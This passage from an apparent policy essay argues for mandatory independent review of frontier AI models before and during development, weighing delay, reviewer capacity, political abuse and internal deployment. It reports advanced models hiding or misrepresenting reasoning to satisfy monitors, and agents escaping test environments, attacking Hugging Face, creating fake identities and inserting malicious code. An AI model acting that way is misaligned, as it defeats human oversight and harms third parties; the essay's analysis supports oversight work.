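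The announced terms do not seem to let assessors block a release. Their influence comes from being able to publish, as it did for the board that challenged AstraZeneca's vaccine figures. Publishing could embarrass a company into delaying a release, but a report published after a four-month project may come too late if the model goes on sale in the second month.

The accord that six companies signed at the White House on 29 September may extend outside review to more developers. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the companies as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and describes the commitments as voluntary. Duball concludes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the United States is keeping to self-regulation. In December the companies agreed to hire external auditors and form internal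 safety-monitoring teams by the end of the month, and to aim for a meeting of an independent board committee by 31 January. But Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that they set no deadline for the auditors to finish.

### The case for mandatory approval

Sexton argues that the United States checks medicines, cars and nuclear technology before the public is exposed to them, and should do the same for the most powerful AI models. Under his proposal, a developer could not release a frontier model that had failed an independent review, but could still decide against releasing one that had passed. The reviewer and the developer would each have a veto, much as a university and its ethics board each have one over a study.

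Sexton wants the review to continue during development and after release, and decisions to be time-limited and as reversible as possible. People who defend critical infrastructure would get access before everyone else. He says he does not want to give the government a standing veto, because it already has one in practice. But a review that a model must pass is also a veto, though unlike the current one, it would require reviewers to follow known rules and base their decisions on evidence.

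OpenAI's record supports part of his case. A partner ignored the joint board in 2022, and in 2026 the company judged for itself whether its safeguards were adequate for its most dangerous model yet. It may well have judged correctly, but an outsider with no stake in the launch would still be a useful check, especially when the developer's own staff fear that the company will decide based on money.

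Sexton considers two possible reviewers. One is CAISI, which would have easier access to classified information. The other is private auditors licensed by the government, which he calls independent verification organisations. The FRONTIER Act, a bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, takes the second approach. An auditor who finds an imminent risk of catastrophe would have to tell the secretary of commerce within 72 hours, and the secretary could suspend or restrict the model. Sexton objects that the bill never requires anyone to decide, before release, whether to block a model. The secretary would be better informed when deciding whether to halt a model, but releases would not need joint approval.

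### Delay, weak reviewers and politics

Reviews could hold back useful models, including those that help people defend computer systems. OpenAI expected even its own safeguards for Astra to slow or stop some legitimate work, such as defensive cybersecurity. A government review could delay such work much longer. OpenAI released or planned three Astra models between September and November, so several newer models might be awaiting review by the time a six-month review of the first ended.

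Giving trusted defenders early access would reduce the harm from delaying a release, and OpenAI did something similar by offering Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers first. A deadline would also help, although lawmakers would have to specify whether a late answer counts as consent, as it once did for new drugs. The delay is easier to justify if the review covers only models above a high danger threshold.

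A second objection is that the reviewers may be unable to test models well enough. Sexton considers CAISI's $15 million budget too small for systematic testing and asks Congress for at least $100 million a year. Private auditors could charge the companies instead, but would then depend on them for income, as commercial ethics boards do. The Fable 5 case also suggests that evaluators can miss weaknesses, since another company found the one that alarmed officials.

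More money would not solve the problem of models that deceive their testers. Mills's sources say the most advanced models sometimes hide or misrepresent their reasoning to satisfy human monitors. A model that deceives the developer during testing could also deceive an outside reviewer who repeats the same tests, and the second approval would then add very little. Reviewers would need their own tests and access to the model's training, which is roughly what Apollo and METR are now trying.

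The Fable 5 order is also the best evidence that a government might use a veto for political ends. Sexton points out that officials treated OpenAI's GPT-5.5 very differently, although it had similar abilities. Anthropic's relationship with the Department of War had broken down, and he asks whether the administration was predisposed to punish the company. He does not prove that it was. The reported weakness may have been reason enough for the order, and customers had no way to find out whether politics played a part.

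This is a serious argument against letting a political appointee decide, but a weaker one against mandatory review, because the government intervened without a law requiring review. Published reasons, a time limit and a right of appeal would make abuse easier to challenge. Private auditors would be more independent of the White House, though under the FRONTIER Act the secretary of commerce would still make the final decision.

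### Rivals and models kept inside the company

A developer that waits for approval may fall behind one that does not. In August 2026 OpenAI paused some work on its models, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Days earlier, Anthropic had said that it saw no need to slow down because its safeguards were strong enough. OpenAI still released Astra within weeks, so the pause evidently did not set it back far, but a longer one might have.

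A legal requirement deals with this problem better than a voluntary one because it would bind every company releasing a frontier model in the United States. It would not bind a foreign developer releasing a model elsewhere, and if that developer published the weights, anyone could download them. The objection is therefore strongest against a long national pause and fairly weak against a review of a few weeks.

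Approval at release also comes too late for some of the worst dangers. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Mills attributes the attack to unreleased models. Anthropic and Meta reported similar escapes during internal tests, and Britain's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during cyber tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). These actions included attempts to create fake online identities and to insert malicious code into an open-source project.

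Strict rules that cover only release could make this worse, because a company could avoid the review by keeping its best models for its own staff. People at both companies are already debating whether to do that with future models. As Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The European Commission may have trouble intervening while a model is still internal, since the AI Act exempts much research and testing done before a model goes on the market.

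The remedy is to require approval earlier. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused some of its frontier training for two weeks and held back certain larger training runs until new security requirements were in place. OpenAI's safety overview of GPT-6 Astra also describes an alignment evaluation that can block a model before employees use it, though this check is still the company's own. The emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act could cover models in development, but only after an auditor had found an imminent danger. The auditor has 72 hours to report the danger, and an agent that has reached the internet can do a lot of harm in that time.
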